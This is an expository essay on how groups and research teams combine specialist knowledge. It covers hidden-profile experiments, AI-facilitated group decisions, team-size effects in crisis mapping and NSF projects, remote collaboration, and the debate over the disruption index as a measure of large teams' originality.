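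A fact is more likely to come up if several people know it. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. In the example above, three people know b1, so the chance that somebody mentions it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Only X knows a2, so its chance is 30%. Each member lacks four of the facts for A and hears 1.2 of them on average, so after the discussion a member knows an average of 4.2 facts for A and 4 for B. This is almost a tie, whereas complete pooling would favor A by 7 to 4.

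The gap widens as groups grow. With ten members, a fact that everyone knows has a 97% chance of coming up, while a fact that one person knows still has only a 30% chance. If the ten have no more time than the three had, each can say less, and the chance for a unique fact falls below 30%.

Members also tend to argue for the option they already prefer. Stasser and Titus suggest that people remember supporting facts more easily and feel that others expect them to defend their choice. Across all their groups, when at least three of the four members preferred the same candidate at the start, that candidate won 30 times out of 31. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, add that members may have too much to remember. Shared facts are probably also easier to believe, since several people can confirm them.

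Groups gain little from discussing facts that all their members already know. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

### Knowing whom to ask

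The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term transactive memory for the way people in a group rely on each other to remember different things. It depends on knowing who knows what, and *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* cites research in which this knowledge improved coordination. Knowing who knows what can also greatly reduce communication, because someone who knows whom to ask needs to talk to only one person.

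Pooling knowledge works best when people know they are missing something. A chip architect knows somebody else has to design the circuit. In a hidden profile task, however, member X has four good reasons to choose option B and no particular reason to ask member Y about option A.

Familiarity may help groups pool what their members know. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three the evidence in a criminal case. Groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the right suspect when everyone had all the evidence, but groups with at least two members who knew each other did best when each member had clues that the others lacked. Gruenfeld and colleagues found that these groups pooled their information, while strangers followed what the researchers call an "aggregation strategy".

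### Groups with an AI facilitator

Two recent experiments gave groups an AI facilitator that knew none of the relevant facts and could only manage the discussion. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three cities for a sporting event. In some groups, OpenAI's model GPT-4o invited quiet members to speak and kept track of the pros and cons. Those groups mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without help. In 61% of them, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of the unaided groups. But only 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% of the unaided groups, a difference that could be due to chance. Human facilitators made no clear difference either.

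Alsobay and colleagues also worked out which city each group would have chosen if it had simply counted the positive and negative facts it mentioned. By this measure, 60% of unaided groups mentioned enough to favor the best city, about twice as many as chose it. With the AI facilitator, 63% did, nearly three times as many as chose it. Many groups therefore shared enough facts but failed to integrate them. Some may have had good reasons to care more about transportation than about the weather, but their choices also depended more on facts about the city that had looked best at the start than on facts about the best one.

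Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success. They asked 138 groups of three to choose among three candidates for a faculty job. The newer model GPT-5 summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members or argued for an alternative whenever it rated one of these steps useful enough. All three members chose the right candidate in 57% of the groups with AI help and 33% of those without. This result did not depend on whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

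Better pooling probably explains only part of this gain. Members held six private facts about the right candidate. Groups without AI help mentioned 1.7 of them on average, groups with private AI messages 1.9, and groups with public ones 2.3. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous. Groups with AI help were much more likely to vote unanimously, so greater agreement may account for some of the improvement.

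The task was also clearer, because Córdova and colleagues told participants that the right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. A group that had the facts only needed to count those ratings, while participants choosing a city had to decide how much each fact mattered. The two experiments also differed in group size and AI model, so comparing them cannot show which difference was decisive. Groups made up only of AI agents often fail at hidden profiles too, as Li, Naito and Shirado report in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025).

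### Mapping a typhoon in teams of up to 32

In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) tested larger teams on crisis mapping, in which volunteers turn social media posts about a disaster into a map for relief agencies. They recruited 258 people online and formed 47 teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Each team had an hour to work through the same 1,567 tweets about a 2012 typhoon in the Philippines. Members had to discard irrelevant tweets, record each case of damage with its type and location, and check existing entries. They could talk in chat rooms, but nobody told them how to organize themselves.

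Mao and colleagues scored the maps against a list of 49 verified events. A map's recall, R, is the share of those events that it includes, and its precision, P, is the share of its entries that are correct. The final score combines them as

F₁ = 2PR/(P + R)

A map with all 49 events and 98 false ones has a recall of 1, a precision of one third and a score of 0.5.

People in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone, although their pay depended on both their own working time and their team's score. They also chose easier work, spending about half as much time as solo workers on classifying events and correspondingly more on sorting tweets, which often took a single click. Many complained that there were too many people to coordinate. Larger teams still produced better maps on average, although Brooks's law might suggest that adding people would backfire.

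To test whether working together was worth the lost effort, Mao and colleagues merged the maps of people who had worked alone. For small numbers of people, the merged maps were generally better than those of real teams. The merged maps' scores peaked at about eight hours of combined work and then fell, because each additional person contributed errors that nobody removed. With 16 or more people, real teams had an average score of 0.535, compared with 0.348 for merged maps.

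The merged maps included more of the real events but scored worse because they also kept every mistake, whereas members of real teams could see and correct each other's entries. In this task, the benefit of integration outweighed a substantial process loss. But the comparison puts the solo workers at a disadvantage, since one editor might have removed much of the difference by deleting mistakes from their merged map. The comparison also rests on only eight real teams of 16 or more.

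The maps measure a team's output, and Mao and colleagues did not test whether anyone in a team of 32 could explain the whole map. The scores also do not give a useful scaling exponent, because they cannot rise above 1 however large the team is.

### When groups do better than individuals

Whether a group has an advantage over individuals depends partly on how complex the task is. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021), Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues asked individuals and groups of three to assign imaginary students to rooms. Each student was worth a different number of points in each room, and rules kept certain students apart. Adding students, rooms and rules made the task more complex. On complex versions, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one, but on simple versions they were not.

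That advantage came from speed. According to a University of Pennsylvania summary, the quality of the groups' solutions fell as the task became more complex, but they worked fast enough to make up for it. A group that has to explain or check a result may not want to trade accuracy for speed.

Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together?*, used the same type of task with 85 people but let group members talk instead of type. Working together improved performance on simple problems and reduced it on complex ones. The apparent reversal may reflect what was measured, since the study scored the quality of the solutions, which was also the groups' weak point in 2021. The study is too small to settle the matter, with seven groups at each level of complexity and just over half the participants the researchers had calculated they needed.

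*The Task Space* is a much broader study, with 1,231 people, 20 tasks and three levels of complexity. In 19 of the tasks, groups of three or six did better than a randomly chosen person working alone, but in only five did they do better than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Complexity again increased the groups' advantage in room assignment, at least over an average individual, but reduced it in a game of Whac-a-Mole, so these results don't support a general rule about complexity.

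The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether members could demonstrate that an answer was correct. Once somebody unscrambles an anagram, everyone else can see that the word is right. Groups were less useful when the correct answer was uncertain. Specialists may therefore combine their knowledge much more easily when they can test the result than when they must judge which of several plausible explanations is best.

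### From an hour among strangers to years among colleagues

Stasser and Titus arranged the facts to mislead people, and nobody knows how often the facts behind real decisions fall into that pattern. The 18% success rate they found therefore does not show how often real groups choose badly.

Experts who work together for years also have advantages that most of these groups lacked. They have time to learn who knows what, and the results on familiar groups suggest that this helps. They can give each other written reports, whereas Stasser and Titus took away the students' descriptions, and Alsobay and colleagues stopped participants from copying facts into the chat. They also have time to specialize. The mapping teams had one hour and no experience, which Mao and colleagues suggest may be why the division of labor helped them so little.

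The facts in these experiments, however, were easy to understand. Anyone who hears that a city has friendly residents can use that fact at once, whereas a biologist who hears why a statistician distrusts a result may need weeks of study to judge whether the statistician is right. Laboratory groups often failed to mention what they knew. Specialists must also teach one another what they know, so each communication channel between them probably takes more time and effort than these experiments suggest.

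Familiarity may also benefit only small groups. Gruenfeld and colleagues studied groups of three, in which each person has only two others to get to know, compared with 299 in a project of 300 people.

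## Research projects spread across universities

Much of the evidence on specialists who work together for years comes from Jonathon Cummings of Duke University and Sara Kiesler, who studied research projects funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

A specialist who joins such a project knows different things from its other members, and may also live in another city and work for another university. Only the difference in knowledge is inherent in adding specialists. An organization with enough money could put all its experts in one building under one set of rules, but they would still have to explain their fields to one another.

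### More universities, fewer results

Cummings and Kiesler's first study, *Collaborative research across disciplinary and organizational boundaries* (2005), covered 62 collaborations that one NSF program supported in 1998 and 1999. Projects with principal investigators (the scientists in charge) from more disciplines reported as many positive outcomes as the rest. Projects with investigators from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer positive outcomes. Bringing distant researchers together in person reduced this disadvantage only slightly.

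A sample of 62 projects is too small to rule out harm from combining disciplines. In a sample of that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, so more disciplines could have done moderate harm without the researchers detecting it. They did detect an effect of involving more universities in the same projects, so that effect was probably larger than any effect of adding disciplines.

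A second, much larger study, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007), examined 491 NSF projects. Projects involving more universities again had fewer outcomes such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. They also carried out fewer coordination activities. The activities that best predicted success were dividing responsibility for tasks and transferring knowledge among the investigators.

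The projects that suffered from this coordination cost coordinated less, so measuring the cost by the time people spend coordinating can miss much of the loss. The simple channel model assumes that every pair of colleagues spends an hour a week coordinating whatever happens, but real scientists can skip meetings. Suppose a team in one building needs 20 hours a month to keep the parts of its work consistent, and spends them. A similar team spread across four universities needs 30 hours but finds time for only 15. The second team spends less time coordinating than the first, yet half of what it needed to settle is still unsettled.

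Knowledge transfer is also the part of this study closest to usable understanding, because it consists of investigators explaining things to one another. But Cummings and Kiesler recorded only whether it took place, and did not test whether a computer scientist could afterward explain or check a biologist's part of the project.

### Whether missing coordination explains the loss

Cummings and Kiesler used a mediation analysis, which splits the relationship between two things into a part that runs through a third and a part that does not. In its basic form,

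total effect = direct effect + a·b

where *a* is the change in coordination that goes with each additional university, and *b* is the change in outcomes that goes with each unit of coordination among projects with the same number of universities. Suppose that each additional university goes with two fewer coordination activities, and each activity with 0.1 more points on a scale of outcomes. Coordination then accounts for a loss of 0.2 points per university. If the total loss is also 0.2, nothing remains for other explanations, such as quarrels over patents that no amount of meeting would settle.

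The analysis showed that insufficient coordination explained the negative relationship between the number of universities and outcomes. If insufficient coordination caused the worse outcomes, projects could recover at least part of the loss by coordinating more, though they would need to find time for it.

There are good reasons to doubt that the link between coordination and success is entirely causal. A project whose main idea fails in its first year has little left to divide up or explain, so failure can reduce coordination as well as result from a lack of it. A capable leader may both organize the work well and produce good results. Success is also partly a matter of judgment, and if the same people report on coordination and success, those pleased with a project may remember more of both.

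The projects weren't randomly assigned to one university or several either. According to a review of research on science teams (Cummings 2018, *Science Policy Research Report*), funding panels favored proposals with more people and more universities even when reviewers had rated them equally good. This preference could have distorted the comparison, because if panels accepted weaker proposals for involving more universities, those projects would have done worse on average even with perfect coordination.

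In the same review, Cummings rates both of these studies as weak causal evidence. He found no published study of team size in science that he could rate as strong, because nobody had run a randomized trial. He suggests starting by randomly assigning proposals to panels that do or do not assess team size and plans for integration.

### What an added member brings to a mixed group

The closest field evidence on adding specialists who differ from one another is *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (2013), by Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues. They counted the publications and citations of 549 research groups before their projects started and again five to nine years later. This avoids relying on scientists' opinions of their own projects, and the earlier counts let them adjust for groups that were already productive. Cummings rates the study as moderate causal evidence.

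Larger groups produced more than smaller ones, but each additional member added less when the group spanned more disciplines or more universities. Harvard Business Review's *Smaller, More-Homogeneous Research Groups Are More Productive per Researcher* (2013) reports that in groups that drew on several disciplines, output per researcher was 42% lower with 13 members than with five.

If each member of the group of five publishes ten papers, the group publishes 50. In the group of 13, each member publishes 5.8, for a total of about 75. The eight extra people add 25 papers, or about three each, which is less than a third of the small group's average. The corresponding scaling exponent is about 0.43, well below the 0.66 to 0.80 that Gote and colleagues found for software teams. An exponent estimated from two group sizes is very rough, but at 0.43 a tenfold increase in output would take about 200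 times as many people.

A simple equation can reproduce the pattern in the study and shows why it matters for adding specialists. Let *n* be the number of members and *h* the number of disciplines, and let

output = a + b·n + d·h − e·n·h

A newcomer from a discipline already in the group adds *b* − *e*·*h*, which shrinks as the group becomes more mixed. A newcomer from a new discipline adds *b* + *d* − *e*·(*n* + *h* + 1). The new expertise adds *d*, but it also makes coordination harder for every existing member, so the amount subtracted grows with the number of members.

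With invented values of 1 for *b* and *d* and 0.1 for *e*, a newcomer from a third discipline adds 1.2 units of output to a group of five with two disciplines, while a newcomer from one of the existing disciplines adds 0.8. In a group of 13 with five disciplines, a newcomer from a sixth adds only 0.1, while one from an existing discipline adds 0.5. A specialist who would be the better addition to a small group can therefore add almost nothing to a large one, which is consistent with the advice of Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues to keep diverse groups small and cohesive.

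Only part of the 42% comes from mixing disciplines. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, studied the groups of 398 principal investigators in the life sciences in the United Kingdom. There too, doubling a group's size less than doubled its publications. They calculate that funders would get more from adding small groups than from enlarging existing ones, unless a postdoc or doctoral student costs less than 20% as much as a principal investigator. Coordination doesn't explain all of this, because postdocs and students are still learning the work, but the result suggests that groups within one broad field also face steeply diminishing returns.

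Scientists in large groups may also give each project less of their time. Cummings notes that published research on science teams contains little on how much each member takes part. If a group's fifth member spends three days a week on the project and its thirteenth spends half a day, output per head falls as the group grows, even if coordination takes no effort. But members of the large mixed groups complained in interviews about unfamiliar colleagues, poor personal chemistry and trouble communicating, so coordination probably accounts for a good part of the decline.

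Cummings illustrates this choice for funders with a program officer who has $1.5 million for either one team of 15 or three teams of five, all proposing the same science. He expects the large team to publish more if its members can work fairly independently, and the three small teams to publish more if members have to combine different disciplines. The large team has 105 communication channels, while the small teams have 30 in total. But his example assumes that five people can do the research. When a problem needs 15 kinds of expertise, three separate teams may publish more papers without anyone combining their findings into a complete answer.

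### Separating distance from expertise

The obstacles in these projects come from three sources, and an organization can do more about some than others. INSciTS's *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams*, slides on the 2007 study, lists the obstacles that come from distance separately from those that come from differences between institutions. Cummings's review adds those that come from disciplines.

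| Source of the cost | Typical problems | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Fewer informal conversations, less awareness of what colleagues are doing, delays, misunderstandings | Working in the same place |
| Institutions | Different teaching calendars, ethics reviews, patent agreements and promotion rules | A common employer or common rules |
| Expertise | Different technical language and different ideas of how to do research | Learning enough of each other's fields |

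The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) describes a study of 120 complex software and hardware projects in which working across cities and working across time zones were each associated with longer coordination delays. Members waited for replies, had to ask for clarification and redid tasks.

The evidence on expertise is thinner and less consistent. The 2005 study of 62 projects found no loss from additional disciplines, but the 2013 study of 549 groups did, separate from the loss due to additional universities. These findings can both be true if new disciplines bring enough benefit to offset their cost in an average project but still make each further member less valuable in a large one. The 2013 result deserves more weight because it rests on more groups and on counted publications. However, that study measures differences in expertise only by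 the principal investigators' disciplines, and two biologists can know less about each other's work than a physicist and an engineer do.

Differences in expertise hinder collaborators somewhat less once they know each other. In *Who collaborates successfully?* (2008), Cummings and Kiesler analyzed 3,911 pairs of collaborators and found that pairs who had already shared a project had stronger working ties. Earlier experience also partly reduced the harm from distance and disciplinary differences. Perhaps people who got along badly the first time did not try again, which would leave the better matches in the sample. The finding agrees with laboratory evidence that familiar groups pool their knowledge better, but it offers little help to a project that has to expand quickly, since most of its new members will be strangers.

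### Remote teams and new ideas

The NSF projects of 1998 and 1999 began before cheap video calls and shared online documents, so findings from them about distance may be out of date. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, studied 4 million patent applications from 1976 to 2020 and 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020. The average distance between coauthors of a paper grew over those years from about 100 km to nearly 1,000 km.

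The disruption index runs from −1 to +1. A work scores higher when later papers cite it instead of the earlier work it built on, and lower when they cite both. When all authors were in the same city, 28% of papers scored above zero, compared with 22% when the authors were on average more than 600 km apart. For patents, the share fell from 67% to 55%. A score above zero is a generous definition of a breakthrough, since more than a quarter of same-city papers reach it. Papers from distant teams also received more citations on average, so the result does not mean that other scientists found them less useful.

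Most of the difference also disappears in a fairer comparison. Lin and colleagues adjusted for field, period, team size, career age, the diversity of the team's knowledge and how closely its members had worked together, and compared papers by the same authors. The share of disruptive papers then fell only from 20.4% to 19.5%, and that of patents from 58.2% to 56.5%. The adjustment holds the mix of expertise roughly constant, so the small remaining difference is closer to the effect of distance alone. It may somewhat understate that effect, since distance can itself prevent people from working closely together, and the adjustment removes that part.

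The comparison also separates distance from institutions. Lin and colleagues counted coauthors in the same city as onsite even when they had different employers, so a team from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, both in Pittsburgh, counts as onsite. Cummings and Kiesler would have counted two universities. The large penalty in the NSF studies and the small one here are therefore estimates of different things, and paperwork between institutions could account for some of the difference.

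Lin and colleagues also used the author contribution statements in 89,575 papers from four journals to examine what team members did. The table shows how often the same scientists took part in each task when they worked onsite and when they worked remotely.

| Task | Onsite | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analyzing data | 58% | 50% |
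| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

These figures are better evidence about understanding than the citation counts are. Somebody who helps conceive a study and write it up has to see how its parts fit together, while somebody who runs one experiment may not need to. Remote teams thus seem to leave understanding of the whole study to fewer members, much as Brooks's surgical team did on purpose. Junior scientists are especially likely to be left out. In remote teams, two authors with the same number of citations had a 33% chance of conceiving the research together, compared with 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. In onsite teams, the chance stayed at about 34%.

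The statements record who did what, but not who understood the work. A team may also invite a scientist from another city because it needs one particular technique, and in that case distance did not cause the scientist's role to be narrow.

Better technology does not seem to have solved the problem. Lin and colleagues found the lower rate of disruptive work in every period they examined. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) describes a study of more than 48,000 information technology workers at a company in India. When they worked from home during the pandemic, they submitted as many ideas as they had from the office, but the ideas were worse on average. When they later split their time between home and office, they submitted fewer. The pandemic changed much more than where people worked, and these were not science teams. Still, both results suggest that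 distance hinders new ideas more than it hinders routine work.

### What the National Academies advise

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, have twice asked a committee how to make team science work better. The National Research Council's 2015 committee named seven features that make team science difficult: large size, geographic dispersion, diverse membership, the need for deep integration of knowledge, shifting membership, poorly aligned goals among teams, and tasks that depend heavily on one another. A project can have any of these without the others, and the committee expects difficulties to accumulate as the number of features grows.

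Several of the committee's nine recommendations concern choosing members to suit the tasks, training them to work together and giving them proper credit. For dispersed teams, the committee recommends building a common vocabulary and considering whether semi-independent units at each site could do some of the work, which would reduce the need for constant electronic communication. It also wants funders to require collaboration plans, and to make interdisciplinary applicants explain how they will integrate their perspectives and methods throughout the project.

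The advice to divide work by site can conflict with the advice on integration. Dividing work by site reduces the need for conversations between sites, but if the statisticians are all in Boston and the biologists all in Seattle, integrating their work requires those conversations. The 2015 committee also cites research in which conflict was highest and trust lowest when a team consisted of two groups in two places. Dividing work by site is therefore a good remedy for distance only when each site has a mix of specialists.

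Ten years later, the committee for the National Academies' 2025 report found that funders and universities took team science more seriously, but research specifically on science teams remained limited and much of the advice still came from studies of other kinds of teams. The committee could not tell whether the collaborative features of newer software make science teams more effective. It judged that several practices could help if teams adapt them to their circumstances, including a written team charter, a shared language, systematic project management and regular discussions of what went well or badly.

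Neither committee gives an optimal team size. Cummings argues that none exists, because a team can grow much larger when its members can work separately than when they must combine their knowledge. His review covers teams of up to about 15 people, so it offers little guidance on teams of 100 specialists.

The 2025 committee also criticizes evaluators for concentrating on what teams produce, especially publications, and neglecting how they function and what happens to their members. It recommends that funders require teams to plan how to measure all three, including what members learn. For example, a team could ask its statistician each year to explain the biologists' latest result, and could record whether the explanations improve as the team grows.

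## Millions of papers: are large teams less disruptive?

The studies of NSF projects each covered at most a few hundred teams. Researchers have also used citation databases, which cover tens of millions of papers, to study whether large teams do a different kind of science from small ones. Most of this work relies on the disruption index, the citation measure on which remote teams scored slightly lower than onsite ones.

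The index is meant to separate results that replace earlier work from results that extend it and so add to what the next generation has to learn. Citations are only a rough sign of what people still have to learn, since physicists rarely cite Newton but still have to learn his mechanics.

### How the index works

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the index in 2017. To score a paper P, they sort later papers into three groups and count each one:

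- N_F is the number of papers that cite P but none of P's references.
- N_B is the number that cite both P and at least one of its references.
- N_R is the number that cite at least one of P's references but not P.

The score is then

disruption index = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

Suppose P cites two earlier papers, X and Y. Later, four papers cite P but neither X nor Y, one cites P and X, three cite only X and two cite only Y. Then N_F is 4, N_B is 1 and N_R is 5, so P scores (4 − 1)/(4 + 1 + 5) = 0.30. A positive score counts as disruptive and a negative one as developing, or consolidating. N_R appears only in the denominator, so later papers that cite the older work without P pull the score toward zero.

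Suppose P had also cited Z, a well-known paper that 20 later papers cite. Two of those 20 are among the four that cite P but not X or Y, and the other 18 cite none of P, X or Y. N_F falls to 2, N_B rises to 3 and N_R rises to 23, so the score drops to −1/28, or −0.04. One more reference has turned a disruptive paper into a slightly developing one. That is correct if P built on Z, but not if its authors cited Z out of courtesy. Much of the argument about team size is about this problem.

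Researchers also have to decide how long after publication to count citations. Some count only the first five years, and others count all citations to date.

### The 2019 result

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) is the best-known study of team size. Its authors analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 and found that disruption fell steadily as team size increased. From teams of one to teams of 50, average disruption fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software, according to AcaWiki's summary of the study.

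The evidence on software is much more limited than the total of about 16 million projects suggests. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), an early version of the study, counts one project as citing another if a core member copied the second project's code while working on the first. Only 26,900 projects had such links, and 69% of those had the maximum disruption score of 1.

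The early version counts papers as highly cited or highly disruptive if they rank in the top 5% on that measure. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Teams of ten were 50% more likely than solo authors to write a highly cited paper, but very unlikely to write a highly disruptive one.

Small teams also cited older and less popular work, and other scientists took longer to notice their papers. Large teams mostly built on recent successes. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans compared large teams' work to "blockbuster sequels" and recommended that funders support many small, largely disconnected efforts.

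Large teams may work on different problems, so Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes and adjusted for topic. In the 2017 version, nearly two thirds of the effect remained. The pattern also held in about 90% of disciplines. The main exceptions were fields such as computer science, whose researchers publish mostly in conference proceedings, which the database did not cover.

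These checks rule out the idea that cautious scientists happen to prefer large teams, but the same scientist may still choose a bold question when working alone and a safe one when 20 colleagues depend on the grant. Two of Wu's later coauthors list thirteen checks from the 2019 study in a table. The list covers journals, self-citations and Nobel Prize papers, among others, but not the number of references.

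### Is science as a whole becoming less disruptive?

Teams grew throughout the period Wu and colleagues studied, partly because scientists specialized. If large teams are less disruptive, science as a whole should have become less disruptive. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that it had, based on 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their finding reached congressional hearings and White House speeches, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. An early version of the paper, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), places the largest declines before 1970 for papers and before 1990 for patents.

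In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found a fault in the data behind the 2023 study. If a database lists no references for a paper, N_B and N_R are both zero, and the paper scores exactly 1 once anyone cites it. An ordinary paper can look perfectly disruptive because its reference list is missing. The data contained 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of 1. A bug in the plotting software left them out of the published charts, but they were still included in the analysis. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers and 100 patents that had scored 1 and had no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work.

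Such errors are more common in older records, so they make early science look more disruptive than it was. When Holst and colleagues removed every paper with a score of 1, the decline for papers almost disappeared. The decline for patents shrank substantially.

A small share of records can have this much influence because most scores are close to zero. Papers with a score of 1 made up 4.3% of the 2023 sample, which added 0.043 to the average. The average score was about 0.040, so the remaining 96% of papers averaged roughly zero.

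In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied by running their critics' statistical model, which treats papers without references as a separate category. The index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly the difference between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize, which scores 0.131. They also objected that Holst and colleagues had drawn their sample of 100 papers from SciSciNet, a free database, whereas the 2023 study mainly used the commercial Web of Science. Of the 48 sampled papers that were also in Web of Science, 45 had references there, and the 2023 study had excluded the other three.

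This is a good answer to the 93% figure. But Holst and colleagues had also found that the decline almost disappeared in their reconstruction of the Web of Science data, and the two sides disagree about whether that reconstruction is sound. Removing every paper with a score of 1 is a crude correction too, since it removes any paper that really did displace its predecessors.

*Nature* published the criticism and a reply together on August 12, 2026. By then the critics had changed their title to the more cautious claim that data errors "can partially drive" the measured decline. VUB, Holst's university in Brussels, nevertheless announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. INSEAD, Park's business school, announced that the decline remains large and that one in five works in the critics' sample was not research but an editorial, obituary, book review or similar item.

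Longer reference lists would be a further problem even if the records were perfect. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, report that the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. Each added reference gives later authors another chance to cite something P cited, as Z did in the example. In their simulated literature, the average index fell while reference lists grew and started to rise when they stopped the growth. In real papers from 1995 to 2015, they found changes in the index too small to matter, with a slight increase after 2005. Park and his coauthors object that most of the decline had happened before 1995.

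*Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?* (2023) adds that a yearly average weights every paper equally. A paper with two citations and a score of −1 cancels out one with 1,000 citations and a score of +1, so a growing number of minor papers can hide a steady supply of major ones.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Park, Leahey and Funk helped to compile, lists 105 studies on the subject. Most report a decline, but many of them use the same index and so share its faults. Studies that don't use citations are more informative. One analyzed the wording of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential fell to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Another study on the list found that the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same.

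Some decline therefore seems likely, but citation data cannot show how large it is. If the number of highly disruptive papers has held steady, specialists get as many results as before that let them set older work aside, but they also get far more papers that add to what they need to know.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index altogether in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. They were responding to a *Science* article that used the index to link a decline in disruption to researchers' age and the absence of mandatory retirement.

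### Controls and citation windows

Long reference lists are also a problem for the team-size result. The Watson and Crick paper on DNA had two authors and six references, and scores 0.96. The 2001 paper on the human genome had more than 200 authors and 452 references, and scores −0.017. Petersen and colleagues took this pair from the 2023 study of remote collaboration, and use it to argue that nobody should compare such papers without adjusting for the number of references.

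They also object to percentiles, because scores cluster so tightly around zero that a drop of 70 percentiles can correspond to a tiny change in the index. The genome paper's score of −0.017, for example, puts it in the bottom 6%.

Petersen and colleagues reanalyzed 7.8 million papers, accounting for the number of references and citations and measuring the index over five years. The negative effect of team size became very small, and it turned positive from about eight coauthors upward. The whole range of the team-size effect was 0.09 standard deviations, which would be about 6 millimeters in the height of adult men.

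In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) reproduced the positive effect over five years but attributed it to the short window. According to the 2017 version of the original study, small teams' work is more likely to go unnoticed for years before people start to cite it. An index that stops after five years leaves out citations that come later.

To test this, Lin and colleagues applied the same statistical model, including its controls for references and citations, to 1.9 million papers from six different years. They counted citations up to 2020, so papers from 2015 had five years to collect them and papers from 1995 had 25. The effect of team size was positive at five years and became negative at about ten. Because papers from 1995 may differ from those of 2015 in other ways, Lin and colleagues also compared short and long windows for the same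 676,831 papers from 2005. The results were nearly identical.

This answers the claim that controlling for references reverses the result, at least with this kind of control. Lin and colleagues defend the direction of the effect but don't argue that it is large, so they leave the point about size unanswered.

### Scoring one reference at a time

In October 2026, Junming Huang and Yu Xie of Princeton University reopened the dispute with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, which used data on about 60 million publications. Their main analysis covered the 47.1 million with at least five references and at least one citation. The average disruption index falls steeply as reference lists grow, becomes negative at around 11 references, and levels off just below zero at about 30. To see how much of this fall is automatic, they shuffled who cited whom, which removed any information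 about disruption from the citations, and found that about 85% of the fall remained.

For this to explain the team-size result, larger teams must also cite more. They do overall, but not in every decade. In the 1980s, solo authors averaged 24.7 references, while the averages for larger team sizes ranged from 20.1 to 22.6. Solo authors write many papers with very short lists and apparently some with very long ones. The short lists affect the result more, because the index changes fastest when lists are short.

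Huang and Xie then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists had the same distribution of lengths as those in solo authors' papers. The recalculated index now showed disruption rising with team size for every citation window they tried, from two years to no limit. The choice of window had mattered for Lin, Li and Wu.

The procedure has a weakness, however, because it deletes references only from papers by teams of two or more. Deleting Z from the reference list of P in the earlier example raises P's score from −0.04 to 0.30, even if P could not exist without Z. Deletion therefore makes teams' papers look more original relative to solo authors' papers, which keep all their references. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion raises the index automatically and ask readers to compare only the direction of the trend. But they delete more references from teams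 with a larger surplus, so the procedure can affect the direction too.

Their second method leaves the lists intact. For each reference *r* of a paper P, they calculate

score for *r* = (papers citing P but not *r* − papers citing both) / (papers citing P, *r* or both)

and average the scores over all of P's references. They call the result the One-Reference Disruption Index, or 1D. Adding a popular reference no longer affects the scores of the others.

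In the example with X and Y, the score for X is (4 − 1)/8 = 0.375 and the score for Y is 5/7 = 0.71, so P has a 1D of 0.54. The table shows what happens if P also cites the popular Z, or a paper W that no later paper cites.

| P's references | Standard index | 1D |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| X, Y and the popular Z | −0.04 | 0.38 |
| X, Y and the obscure W | 0.30 | 0.70 |

1D is less sensitive than the standard index to the popular reference, as Huang and Xie intended. But the obscure reference raises 1D and leaves the standard index unchanged, even though citing something that everybody else has forgotten doesn't make a paper more disruptive.

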